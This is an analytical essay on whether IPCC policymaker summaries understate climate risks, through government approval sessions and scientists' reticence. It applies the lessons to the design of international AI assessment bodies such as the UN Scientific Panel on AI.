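The Berlin session may have been unusually bad. Much of what outsiders know about approval comes from participants with a grievance or an achievement to report, and *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* says that nobody had evaluated the process comprehensively. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) tried to fill this gap by analysing revisions, following one summary through every stage. Most of the changes from government review and approval came before the session opened, and these mainly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes made during the session had more to do with policy relevance, the range of examples and nuances of expert judgement. Review and approval made some summaries easier to read, but not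 others.

These findings are evidence against the idea that delegates mostly damage a finished text. They are weaker evidence on over-caution, because an author who revises a sentence for rigour may be adding a hedge or removing one. It is also unclear whether authors who make most of their changes before the session are responding to good comments or conceding early to avoid a dispute.

Chris Field, who co-wrote the study, also had a stake in the answer, having co-chaired the IPCC's working group on impacts and adaptation. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

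The length of a summary is a poor measure of its strength, because a summary can grow while its clearest findings disappear or become harder to find. Hughes cites figures from Mach and colleagues showing that summaries grew by an average of 17 to 53% during approval in the fourth and fifth rounds. The 2022 summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53. Hughes suspects that some governments wanted it to be long because short messages spread more widely.

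The account by Gutiérrez and colleagues allows a rough comparison of individual statements before and after the Berlin session. The examples below are a selection, so the share of them that was weakened does not show how often delegates weakened the text overall.

| Subject | Text before the session | Approved text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions by groups of countries | Four figures and related text | Deleted | Leaves out which groups drove the trend |
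| CO₂ emitted since 1750 | "More than half" in the last 40 years, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes | "About half", without the totals | Slightly weaker |
| High warming | Higher temperatures "cannot be excluded" | Deleted | Weaker |
| Projected warming without further action | Median values removed | Median values restored | More informative |
| Growth in emissions, 2000–2010 | About 75% from energy supply and industry | Energy supply 47%, industry 30%, transport 11%, buildings 3% | More precise |
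| Ending fossil fuel subsidies | "Significant" cuts in emissions, at a net gain to society | Cuts in emissions, with no size or gain stated | Weaker |

The deletion of the sentence on high warming comes closest to over-caution about the danger itself. The sentence warned that temperatures could go above the projections because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. China suggested deleting it, and the other delegates agreed. The summary also gave a wider range of temperatures to show this uncertainty, so the deletion mattered less than it seems to. In the same paragraph, Saint Lucia and Norway persuaded the session to restore the median values.

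An attempt to weaken the sentence on emissions growth helped to make it more exact. Saudi Arabia, supported by Qatar and Egypt, objected to singling out energy supply and industry. The UK, Germany and others defended the sentence as one of the clearest in the summary. An informal group then produced a figure for each of four sectors, with energy supply and industry still at the top.

The authors themselves agreed to drop some detail on subsidies. Their draft included a footnote estimating how much emissions would fall. Saudi Arabia opposed the footnote, and the US disliked it because US estimates were higher. The authors replied that the projected cuts were not very large and that they could accept the deletion.

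### Blame and danger

Most of the material that delegates removed in Berlin concerned responsibility for climate change. The approved summary kept the findings that emissions were rising, that burning fossil fuels and industrial processes had caused about 78% of the increase since 1970, and that economic growth was contributing much more than before. It left out which groups of countries had driven the latest rise, although the draft had described this pattern and the evidence supported it. This omission was over-caution about a trend, but it did little to make climate change look less dangerous.

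The written comments that Hughes collected on the draft show the same preoccupation on both sides. She had to infer where most of them came from, because the IPCC had removed the countries' names. One commenter, whose view matched the position of developed countries, called the statement that those countries "bear much of the causal responsibility" biased and factually incorrect. Commenters on the other side asked for more about historical emissions, or for the removal of a phrase about the rapid growth of emissions in developing countries. Each side tried to make its own share of the responsibility look smaller, which did not require disputing how much the planet would warm.

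Responsibility and danger are harder to separate when the dispute is about a cause. In a later example, EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the summary of the sixth round's Synthesis Report to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia resisted and the sentence was left out. If this journalist's account of the negotiations is right, the summary lost a plain statement that would have helped a reader see what to do about the risk.

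Pressure to weaken the text also has limits. In the 1995 dispute, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being named in a footnote as the only country that disagreed. Other governments use the sessions to defend strong findings. Hughes counted the interventions recorded during the approval of the sixth round's three main summaries. The EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the US made 59% of them. Three small Caribbean states, Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago, made another 6%, often to support the authors or to speak about the urgency of the problem. She found that most interventions change only the wording or the order of sentences, which sometimes makes the text clearer.

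Some critics have even accused the IPCC of exaggerating in an approved summary. In April 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* claimed that the IPCC had "sexed up" its summary on impacts and adaptation compared with the full report. The IPCC (2014) denied this and argued that the newspaper's own evidence proved the opposite.

A veto can also leave a body without an approved summary. The IPCC came close to this in 1995, when developing countries rejected text that assigned a higher economic value to human lives in richer countries, and the IPCC had to hold an extra session. More recently, the UN Environment Programme published the seventh Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7) in December 2025 after governments had reportedly failed to approve its summary. Such a failure need not weaken the findings in the main report, but it removes the short, government-backed document that ministers are most likely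 to read. A chair who fears that outcome has a reason to accept deletions, and one determined delegation can exploit that fear.

A larger problem for this view is that governments do not approve the chapters. If the chapters also understate risks, as critics have argued about the IPCC's projections of sea-level rise, the approval session cannot have caused it. Authors could still have softened a chapter because they expected government comments, but they had much less reason to, since no delegation can hold up a chapter sentence until they change it.

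### Without an approval session

The AI bodies do not face the pressure that did the most damage at the IPCC's approval session in Berlin. No delegation can hold up the AI Safety Report or a UN Panel report at one in the morning and ask for a paragraph in exchange for letting the work continue. Bengio or the Panel's members could still cut three-quarters of a section, but the decision would be their own. If a nominee to the AI Safety Report were overruled and the objection appeared in a footnote, the outcome would resemble that of objections to the IPCC's chapters, where the disputed material stayed and the disagreement was recorded.

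The conflict of interest Stavins described is also weaker for AI assessments. Delegates in Berlin fought over charts because a new climate agreement would divide obligations among their countries, and each had endorsed the document that others would quote. There is no comparable negotiation over AI so far, and governments can disown an AI assessment they never approved. Their nominees may still dislike a chart showing which countries build the most dangerous systems, but they have less to lose if it appears.

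People who write AI assessments also have no reason to word their drafts with an approval session in mind. A writer on the AI Safety Report may soften a sentence to spare the chair an argument with a nominee, and the UN Panel's members face the General Assembly's review in 2027. These pressures are weaker than a veto because a writer who ignores them can still publish the original sentence.

The AI bodies have also given up the help that some governments provide. Saint Lucia and Norway could insist in open session in Berlin that the authors put the median warming figures back. A small country that finds an AI report too timid can send a comment through its nominee, if it has one, or complain after publication.

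## The view that scientists themselves are the main cause

Delegates do not negotiate the IPCC's chapters, yet critics have found that the chapters also understate risks, especially in their projections of sea-level rise. Some researchers who study assessments therefore attribute the understatement to the scientists who write them. They argue that scientists learn to distrust alarming results and keep that habit when they write for governments.

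The best-known version of this view comes from *Climate change prediction* (2013), written by two historians of science, an anthropologist and a climate scientist who had written for the IPCC. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". On their account, scientists value restraint, scepticism and dispassion, and a dramatic result stirs emotion that feels out of place in their work. Researchers therefore ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than before accepting a reassuring one, perhaps without noticing.

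A general fear of being wrong would make scientists avoid high and low estimates alike, so it does not explain this pattern. The climate scientist James Hansen gave part of the explanation in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). He granted that caution has merits but warned that too much of it could "lock in future disasters". He later added that scientists fear raising a false alarm about a danger more than they fear doing too little about a real one.

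Statistical convention also guards more against false alarms than against missed dangers. Researchers usually set their tests so that they wrongly report an effect at most 5% of the time when none exists, but they set no equally strict limit on missing a real effect. Small studies might miss half of real dangers while raising false alarms about at most 5% of harmless things.

Political attacks could also explain the caution. After the IPCC's 1995 report attributed warming to human activity, the fossil fuel industry vilified Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter. Brysse and colleagues accept that such attacks matter, but think they reinforce a tendency toward caution that scientists already have. To separate the two influences, they examine the dispute over whether a giant meteorite killed the dinosaurs, in which no industry had a stake. Many geologists in the 1980s resisted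 the idea partly because it was so spectacular. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that a colleague would prefer the hypothesis that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". The example is weaker evidence about other fields, since geologists had a long tradition of explaining the past by gradual change, which physicists and chemists do not share.

### Projections and outcomes

Brysse and colleagues collected other researchers' comparisons of projections with observations rather than making their own. Most of these comparisons were published between 2007 and 2009.

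| Subject | IPCC projection | Later finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 2001 report: average rise of less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Temperature | 2001 report: a range of warming from 1990 | 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | Within the range |
| Temperature and sea level | 1990 report: central projections | Both rose more slowly | Too high |
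| Summer sea ice in the Arctic | Models in the 2007 report | Faster retreat than any of the models simulated | Too low |
| Strongest hurricanes | 2007 report: further intensification "likely" | A 2010 expert review reached a slightly weaker conclusion | Slightly bolder than the review |

Projections of sea level rise and sea ice loss were too low, while temperature projections were about right after 1990. Brysse and colleagues also point out that none of the IPCC's projections at the time included the effect of thawing frozen ground, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere and could speed up warming as it thaws.

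There is less evidence on sea level than there appears to be. The comparison with the 2001 report comes from a 2007 article by Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues. Rahmstorf also co-wrote *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review that found sea level rising about 80% faster than the IPCC had projected. The two publications used much of the same data, though Brysse and colleagues present the review as an independent analysis by a different group. The period from 1993 to 2006 is also an odd test of a forecast published in 2001, because more than half of it was already over. The comparison therefore shows partly that the models did not reproduce the recent past.

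### The Arctic ozone warning

In January 1992 NASA scientists found greatly raised levels of chlorine monoxide high above the Arctic. This chemical is a sign that severe ozone loss may follow when sunlight returns in spring. In February they warned the press that a major ozone hole could open within months. But the late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles on which some of the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared.

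The *Washington Times* accused NASA of creating a panic for ideological reasons, and some scientists also criticized the agency. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11, after a long cold spell, Arctic ozone did fall to its lowest recorded level.

The 1992 warning shows how scientists might learn to fear overestimating a danger more than underestimating it, although the warning itself was an overestimate and so not an example of over-caution. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

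Their interviews with ozone researchers bear more directly on assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. If they were right, IPCC authors wrote something milder than they believed, which is what over-caution means. But these are two people's impressions of a very large group, and nobody recorded the authors' private estimates at the time.

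"The limits of consensus", a 2007 article in *Science* by Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors, describes a clearer example of an understated risk, also from ozone research. From 1974 onwards, scientists projected ozone loss with models of reactions between gases. Most researchers had discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and the assessments generally played down the resulting uncertainty. In 1985 scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which the missing reactions turned out to explain.

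### The sea-level range of 2007

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. Much of it rests on ground below sea level, which could make it unstable. In 2001 the IPCC said the ice sheet was "very unlikely" to contribute substantially to sea-level rise during the twenty-first century, but added that scientists still did not understand the movement of the ice well enough. It estimated that the ice sheet could add up to three metres over the next thousand years.

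New observations soon undermined this account. In 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, which floats beside the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks. The glaciers behind it then flowed faster into the sea, apparently because the shelf was no longer holding them back. Satellites showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models had simulated.

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by between 18 and 59 centimetres from the end of the twentieth century to the 2090s. The lower figure is the bottom of the range for the lowest-emissions scenario, and the upper figure is the top of the range for the highest. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, reproduced the IPCC's table of projections, whose heading described a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

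The models covered the expansion of sea water as it warms, the melting of mountain glaciers, and snowfall and melting on the surface of the ice sheets. To allow for the glaciers that had sped up, the IPCC (2007) estimated how much they had added to sea level each year between 1993 and 2003, and assumed they would keep adding the same amount each year for the rest of the century. The range therefore left out any later change in how fast the ice flowed.

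The IPCC also calculated the rise under two other assumptions. If the acceleration was temporary and its effect faded exponentially, with about 37% left after a century, the projected rise would be 2 centimetres smaller. If the flow instead increased in proportion to global temperature, the top of the range would go up from 59 centimetres to between 69 and 79. The IPCC stressed that it could not assess how likely these alternatives were.

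Assuming constant flow could understate the rise by much more than it could overstate it, although the assumption looks neutral because it lies between the other two. If flow was lower than assumed, the table overstated the rise by 2 centimetres, but if flow was higher, the table understated the top of the range by at least 10 centimetres. According to the summary, even values above 79 centimetres "cannot be excluded".

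#### Why the authors gave no number

According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors had other options. They could have kept using the old models and explained the models' faults. They considered publishing rough estimates from several simpler methods, but much of that research was new and not yet peer-reviewed. They also considered presenting their figures as a probable lower bound.

Experts disagreed about what the new observations meant. Some thought the faster flow was a fluctuation lasting a decade or so, while others thought rapid loss could be close. Still others thought the data supported no conclusion about the near future, and made no estimate. The summary reported "no consensus" on the size of the effect and also dropped the earlier estimate for the next thousand years.

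*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) reconstructed the decision from interviews and IPCC documents. It found that the new data were only part of the reason, and that the choice of authors and how they worked together also mattered. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) adds that the IPCC had split the subject among four chapters, on observed ice, the oceans, ancient climates and future projections, which made it hard to give a coherent account of how views of the ice sheet had changed. The chapter on ice reported that Antarctica had recently been losing mass, while the models used for the projections showed it gaining mass from extra snow.

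*Discerning Experts* also describes a "felt need" among scientists to speak with one voice, so that officials don't mistake disagreement for ignorance. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a Scientific American article by three of the book's authors, explains how this lowers an estimate. Suppose most experts put a quantity between 1 and 10, but a few think it could reach 100. Everyone accepts values from 1 to 10, so that range becomes the consensus and the higher values are left out.

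If eight of ten experts see no chance of a value above 10 and the other two see a 20% chance, the average of their probabilities is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in 25. A statement that all ten must endorse leaves this chance out. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, like those in the 2007 table, also leaves it out, because such a range omits the top 5% by design. A reader who wants to know about the worst outcomes therefore needs something other than the usual range, even if the authors are not cautious at all.

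Agreement on a minimum does not always produce a low estimate. If the dissenters had expected unusually little ice loss, the same rule would have removed their low values. The people O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to extracts that the climate scientist Judith Curry published on her blog (Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*). This fits poorly with the later book, although authors may feel a need to agree without anyone pressing them. In this case they reported that there was no agreement and left the disputed quantity out of the table.

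The IPCC's 2007 volume on the effects of climate change, written by other scientists under the same rules, stated with "medium confidence" that warming of 1 to 4 °C would cause at least partial loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly of the West Antarctic one. It put the resulting sea-level rise at 4 to 6 metres or more, over centuries to millennia. A long-term estimate was easier to agree on than one for 2100, but the volume on physical science did not give even a long-term figure for West Antarctica. Since both volumes followed the same rules, the IPCC's procedures cannot have forced the omission. Governments did not remove the warning during approval either, as the summary they approved mentioned the possible extra 10 to 20 centimetres.

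#### Table and text

In *The limits of consensus*, Oppenheimer and his co-authors complained that policymakers would focus on the published numbers and overlook what those numbers left out. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group responsible for the report, and her colleagues called several of the paper's statements misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, their defence was that the report had openly said its authors could reach no consensus on the size of the rapid ice loss. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that a verbal qualification is different from a number in a prominent table.

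Newspaper coverage supported their view. According to RealClimate, some articles reported that the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 centimetres to 59, though the new range left out part of the possible rise. Solomon and her colleagues could fairly say that nobody had hidden the risk, but many readers still thought it had shrunk.

The next IPCC report, published in 2013, included the missing process and projected for the first time how much Antarctic ice flow would contribute to sea-level rise this century. This and other changes raised the estimate for 2100 by about 60%, according to Oppenheimer and colleagues, and some scientists still thought it too low. In 2021 the IPCC wrote, in a summary that governments approved line by line, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. It attached "low confidence" to the figure.

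The reports of 2001 and 2007 offer the best evidence in this case for a double standard. In 2001 the IPCC gave a reassuring verdict, "very unlikely", although it admitted that scientists understood the ice poorly. In 2007 it gave no estimate of a larger rise because scientists understood the ice poorly. But new authors with new data wrote the 2007 report, and they may have had higher standards. Curry faults the 2001 report for overconfidence and the 2007 report for not clearly explaining what had changed.

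### Words with fixed meanings

The IPCC uses calibrated language to make its judgements comparable. One set of terms gives probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale runs from "very low" to "very high" confidence. Authors choose a level by judging the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees. Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, a probability term normally implies high or very high confidence unless the authors state otherwise. Under the same guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they present them.

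These rules treat alarming and reassuring findings alike, but can affect them differently. Sudden and extreme events have few precedents, so researchers usually know less about them than about gradual change, and disagree more. Even an impartial author will then give the worst outcomes the lowest confidence labels, and may leave them out of a short summary. A hurried reader may also take "low confidence that the ice will collapse" to mean that it probably won't, when it means only that the authors don't know enough to say.

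The labels can be hard to compare, as the IPCC's findings on hurricanes show. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "more likely than not" (a probability above 50%) that humans had contributed to the increase in intense storms. Brysse and colleagues note that in a special report five years later, it had "low confidence" in the same link. A reader cannot tell whether the IPCC now thought a human contribution less probable or had only become less willing to name a probability.

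Robert Kopp and colleagues examined how IPCC reports from 1990 to 2021 described uncertain, high-end sea-level rise. They were interested in cases where experts can interpret the same facts very differently, as Rutgers' *Assessment of How Climate Scientists Communicate Risk Shows Imperfections, Improvements* explains. They warned that some of the wording could lead policymakers to neglect the worst outcomes. One way to avoid this is to give the number and the low confidence together, as the 2021 sentence about 2 metres does.

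Calibrated terms do not guarantee a sound judgement either. The IPCC labelled its false claim about Himalayan glaciers "very likely" (RealClimate, 2010).

Neither the UN Panel nor the AI Safety Report appears to use such a scale. The UN Panel's hedges, such as "poorly understood" and "soon", are not tied to a stated level of confidence or probability. The AI Safety Report also uses ordinary words to express how sure its writers are.

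AI authors therefore don't have to label thin evidence "low confidence", so they can describe a poorly understood danger prominently. But ordinary words also leave more room for undetectable over-caution. If an IPCC author who believes that an event has a 70% chance writes "unlikely", the word contradicts that belief under the IPCC's scale. An AI author with the same belief can write that the event "could" happen, and the sentence will be true. If the next edition says "may", readers will not know whether the writers changed their assessment or only their wording.

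### Bias or honest uncertainty

Most of the evidence for least drama concerns sea level, so the apparent pattern may come largely from one unusually difficult subject. Oppenheimer and colleagues studied assessments of acid rain, ozone and the ice sheet, and do not claim these are representative. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a small share of all climate projections. A random sample of projections from IPCC reports might show a weaker pattern, or none.

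The hypothesis does not easily explain the projections of warming itself. Warming is the most prominent projection and an alarming one, yet the reports after 1990 did not systematically understate it. In a Science Feedback review of a newspaper article that accused scientists of drastic underestimation, Amber Kerr, an agricultural researcher at the University of California, Davis, called predictions of the overall pace of warming "broadly accurate" since at least 1990. If restraint made scientists avoid dramatic findings in general, their temperature projections should have been too low as well. The record better supports the narrower claim that scientists understate processes their trusted models cannot yet represent, such as cracking ice shelves, thawing ground or chemistry on cloud particles.

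This narrower claim could be true even if scientists had no emotional bias against drama. Scientists usually model gradual processes before abrupt ones, and a model that omits a process will miss its effects, so authors who trust only established models will produce low estimates. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that several causes may be at work. To isolate the one they propose, a researcher could give scientists two studies of equal quality, one with a mild result and one with an alarming result, and see whether they ask for more proof of the second. The published cases do not include such an experiment.

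The hypothesis is also hard to refute with case histories. Brysse and colleagues count a sea level projection that was too low as a sign of restraint, and use an ozone warning that proved wrong to explain why scientists became restrained. Both readings are plausible, but if errors in either direction can support the hypothesis, it needs other evidence.

Demanding strong proof of an alarming result can also be the right policy. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024) discuss an influential study that projected rapid sea-level rise from Antarctica. They warn that planners who accept such a result too early may adapt in the wrong way and suffer "whiplash" when the estimate changes. They want a diverse group of experts to judge the evidence strong enough before planners act on it in the near term. If a city builds a sea wall for two metres of water and the water rises by half a metre, it has spent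 money it could have used for other things.

But that test applies to building the wall. An assessment can report a disputed estimate along with how weak the evidence is, and leave the city to decide. The IPCC had good reasons in 2007 not to endorse a single figure for rapid ice loss, but weaker reasons to print a table that stopped at 59 centimetres when the report's own chapter contained a calculation that reached 79. Several of the scientists involved have said that it was the best judgement possible at the time. That may be true of the science, but the layout of the table was a separate choice, and it made the risk look smaller than they knew it might be.

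### Habits that any expert body could share

None of the choices behind the 2007 table required government involvement. In any assessment, authors can prefer results from established models, divide a subject so that no one has to describe the whole danger, or leave out a quantity on which they disagree. They can also stay close to the previous edition. Oppenheimer and colleagues call this "anchoring", and think it took another IPCC report to dislodge the old view of a stable ice sheet. Anchoring is now possible in the AI Safety Report, which has a second full edition, and will be possible in the UN Panel's next annual report, which will follow its first.

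The fear of crying wolf may be weaker in AI. Bengio and other leading researchers have publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI, so an author who raises such a risk is not alone. Critics do accuse them of hype, however, and Brysse and colleagues think attacks of this kind made climate scientists more careful. Both AI bodies are too new for anyone to compare a long run of their projections with outcomes.

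Leaving out the number is the habit most likely to carry over. Scientists have no established model of how people might lose control of AI systems, so they have even less to calculate with than scientists had for the ice sheets. The decision not to give a probability in the September brief resembles the IPCC's decision in 2007, but it is less likely to mislead because there is no table beside it with a smaller, reassuring figure for readers to remember. How much the forty members' search for agreement adds to such omissions is a separate matter, as is the delay before research on new systems is published.

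O'Reilly and colleagues suggested that the ice-sheet authors could have published the full range of numbers and scenarios and made their disagreement clear. An AI body could do the same, without needing any government's approval, by publishing its members' separate estimates of a danger and the reasons for the highest and lowest.

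## The view that governments should have a hand in the text

A body that doesn't need governments' approval can publish its strongest sentences unchanged, but governments may then ignore them. People who want governments to have a say in the text accept that delegates tend to make a summary milder, but they think it would be worse for governments to ignore it.

Tony Oweke makes part of this case in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that governments treat an institution as legitimate when it responds to their priorities, represents countries in different situations and pays attention to the political context in which they make decisions. Scientists who work in complete isolation from governments may produce credible findings that are irrelevant to policymakers. He also warns that too much government involvement can compromise scientific credibility, so his argument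 supports some link with governments but not necessarily a veto.

The case for approval is that a government finds it harder to dispute a sentence it has approved, because its own delegate was in the room and could have objected. Negotiators can then argue about who should act without first arguing about whether the danger exists. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, write that line-by-line approval "ensures political buy-in" from all 195 governments in the IPCC. They add that its assessments formed the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement.

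Government approval of the text is worthwhile if it raises acceptance enough to make up for the weaker wording. Suppose that a government takes ten useful measures if it accepts a strong warning, seven if it accepts a milder one, and none if it rejects the warning. If it has a 50% chance of accepting the strong version, it will take five measures on average. The milder version leads to more measures if approval raises the chance of acceptance to 80% (5.6 on average), but fewer if approval raises it only to 60% (4.2). Researchers have studied how much approval weakens a text far more closely than how much it raises acceptance.

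### Whether approval binds governments

Governments behave as though approved wording matters. In 2014, Saudi Arabia insisted on a written record of its disagreement with the IPCC's chapters, which it probably would not have done if it thought it could disown them later. But the summary is also the part that ministers and journalists read, so delegations would have reason to fight over it even if their approval were not binding.

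Governments' behaviour after they approve a summary is a better test of the claim, and it offers little support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on warming of 1.5 °C. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. They did not dispute a particular sentence, so their approval may have restrained them a little, but it had not won their political support. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies, although US delegates had helped to approve IPCC summaries for decades. The IPCC is open to every UN member state, so a later president could reverse this.

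The founding of the UN Panel is a similar test, but of support for an institution rather than a scientific finding. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. That same morning, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States called for a vote on a different resolution and was the only country to vote against it. It was clearly willing to stand alone in public, yet it let the AI resolution pass and then opposed the Panel less than six months later.

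Governments can also use an agreed text to constrain the scientists. When the co-chairs of the UN Panel met the General Assembly in June 2026, India reminded them that governments had adopted the Panel's terms of reference by consensus, and asked for "strict adherence" to them (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript).

A researcher could test the claim about approval more directly by comparing how often governments later disputed findings that reached an IPCC summary with how often they disputed findings that stayed in the chapters. The income groups that delegates deleted in Berlin would be a good first case. Velasco and colleagues do not make this comparison. They also list the drawbacks of approval, including delay, political bargaining over scientific summaries and the softening of some findings.

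### The Oxford proposal

While governments were negotiating the UN Panel's design, three academics proposed a way to give them influence over the text without giving each a veto. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, called for the General Assembly to elect forty member states to an Advisory Council for three-year terms. One option was to reserve three or four seats for each region and open the rest to any country. The paper also called for the leading AI countries to have seats automatically.

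A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry would write the annual report. The Council would approve the choice of experts. It could change their wording only by a two-thirds vote, which means 27 states if all forty vote. A single state could add a dissenting footnote but could not hold up the text. The Council would try to approve the whole report by consensus and, failing that, could approve it by a two-thirds vote.

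In Berlin, this two-thirds rule would probably have kept the figures on income groups in the text. Deleting them would have required the votes of 72 of the 107 governments at the session, and about a dozen put their disagreement on record. Many of the sentences on international cooperation would also have stayed in, since the group that cut them sometimes did so because one or two countries objected.

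A large coalition, however, would have more power than it has at the IPCC, where delegates have to persuade the authors that a change is consistent with the underlying chapter. Under the Oxford proposal, 27 states could overrule the experts, and the proposal includes no test of whether their wording matches the evidence. The bloc of developing countries for which Oweke negotiated has 134 members, or 69% of the General Assembly. If the Council had the same balance, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it would need to amend the report. Its members often disagree, though. Saint Lucia and Saudi Arabia both belong to it, and they took opposite sides over the deletions in Berlin. A smaller group would also have some bargaining power, because 14 states could block approval of the whole report.

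Morse and colleagues argue that support from member states would bring a report more publicity and more influence on policy. They cite the councils of governments that oversee the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But those organisations set standards for aircraft and nuclear facilities, and governments have an obvious reason to vote on standards they will have to apply. The councils are weaker precedents for having governments vote on a description of the evidence.

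### How the drafts changed

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the UN Panel and circulated a series of drafts in 2025. According to Oweke, the developing countries wanted a limited channel for guiding the Panel and a greater role in nominating its experts.

| Text, 2025 | Choice of experts | Regular channel for governments | Future of the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations, overseen by a selection committee | Suggestions from the Global Dialogue | Possible review in the Assembly's 82nd session |
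| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Suggestions passed on from the Global Dialogue | Review in the 82nd session |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them chosen by states | A "Plenary on AI", twice a year | Review in the 82nd session |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list; Assembly appoints | One meeting a year with the Assembly | Review in the 82nd session |
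| Third revision, June or July | The same, with at most two members of one nationality | Up to two meetings a year | Assembly may decide whether the Panel continues |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but with no mention of states' nominations and no limit by nationality | Up to two meetings a year | The same |
| Resolution, 26 August | States' nominations and the limit by nationality restored | Up to two meetings a year | The same |

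None of these texts let governments approve or amend a report. Morse and colleagues therefore asked for more government control than any of the drafts offered, including the one they were commenting on. The forty advisers in the zero draft would have served in a personal capacity and contributed to work led by the experts, whereas the Oxford Council would have consisted of states.

The first revision came closest to the channel Oweke describes. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it proposed a Plenary on AI, a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have discussed the Panel's work, provided "input" and elected half of the committee that appointed the members. The proposal for a Plenary lasted less than three weeks. Costa Rica and Spain circulated a second revision, offering "bridging proposals" on the points where governments disagreed (United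 Nations, 2025), and it had neither the Plenary nor the appointment committee.

The drafts do not record who asked for the Plenary or who had it removed, so the explanation depends on Oweke, who represented one of the parties. GPD's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written at the time, fits his account. It reports that in mid-June the developing countries said they could not support the draft and stressed the primacy of member states in governing AI. GPD, a human rights organisation, disliked the second revision because it thought the new method of appointment gave states too large a role.

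On 17 July, Chan Valverde (2025), who led the talks for Costa Rica, and her Spanish counterpart put the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", meaning that governments would be taken to agree unless one objected by 1 p.m. the next day. This revision dropped the request that the Secretary-General give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, but the August resolution includes it, so the talks evidently continued after the deadline. Some governments wanted still more control over appointments. Iran said that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*).

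Another change in the drafts bears more directly on over-caution. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the February text, proposed that the Panel scan the horizon and offer "early warnings" on rapidly evolving AI. The final resolution omits this task and calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) had asked for a clear statement that the Panel does not conduct new research, and the phrase about existing research appeared in the next revision. The request may not have caused the change, since governments could have wanted the same thing. The Panel's members can still warn of a danger that researchers have already described, but they have a weaker mandate for a judgement that goes beyond published work.

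### The appointment vote

The General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States requested the recorded vote. There were 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

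The US delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. An approval session would probably not have answered this objection. A government that denies the UN's competence to assess AI is unlikely to accept the findings just because its delegate helped edit them, and under rules like the IPCC's, that delegate could also have delayed agreement on the wording.

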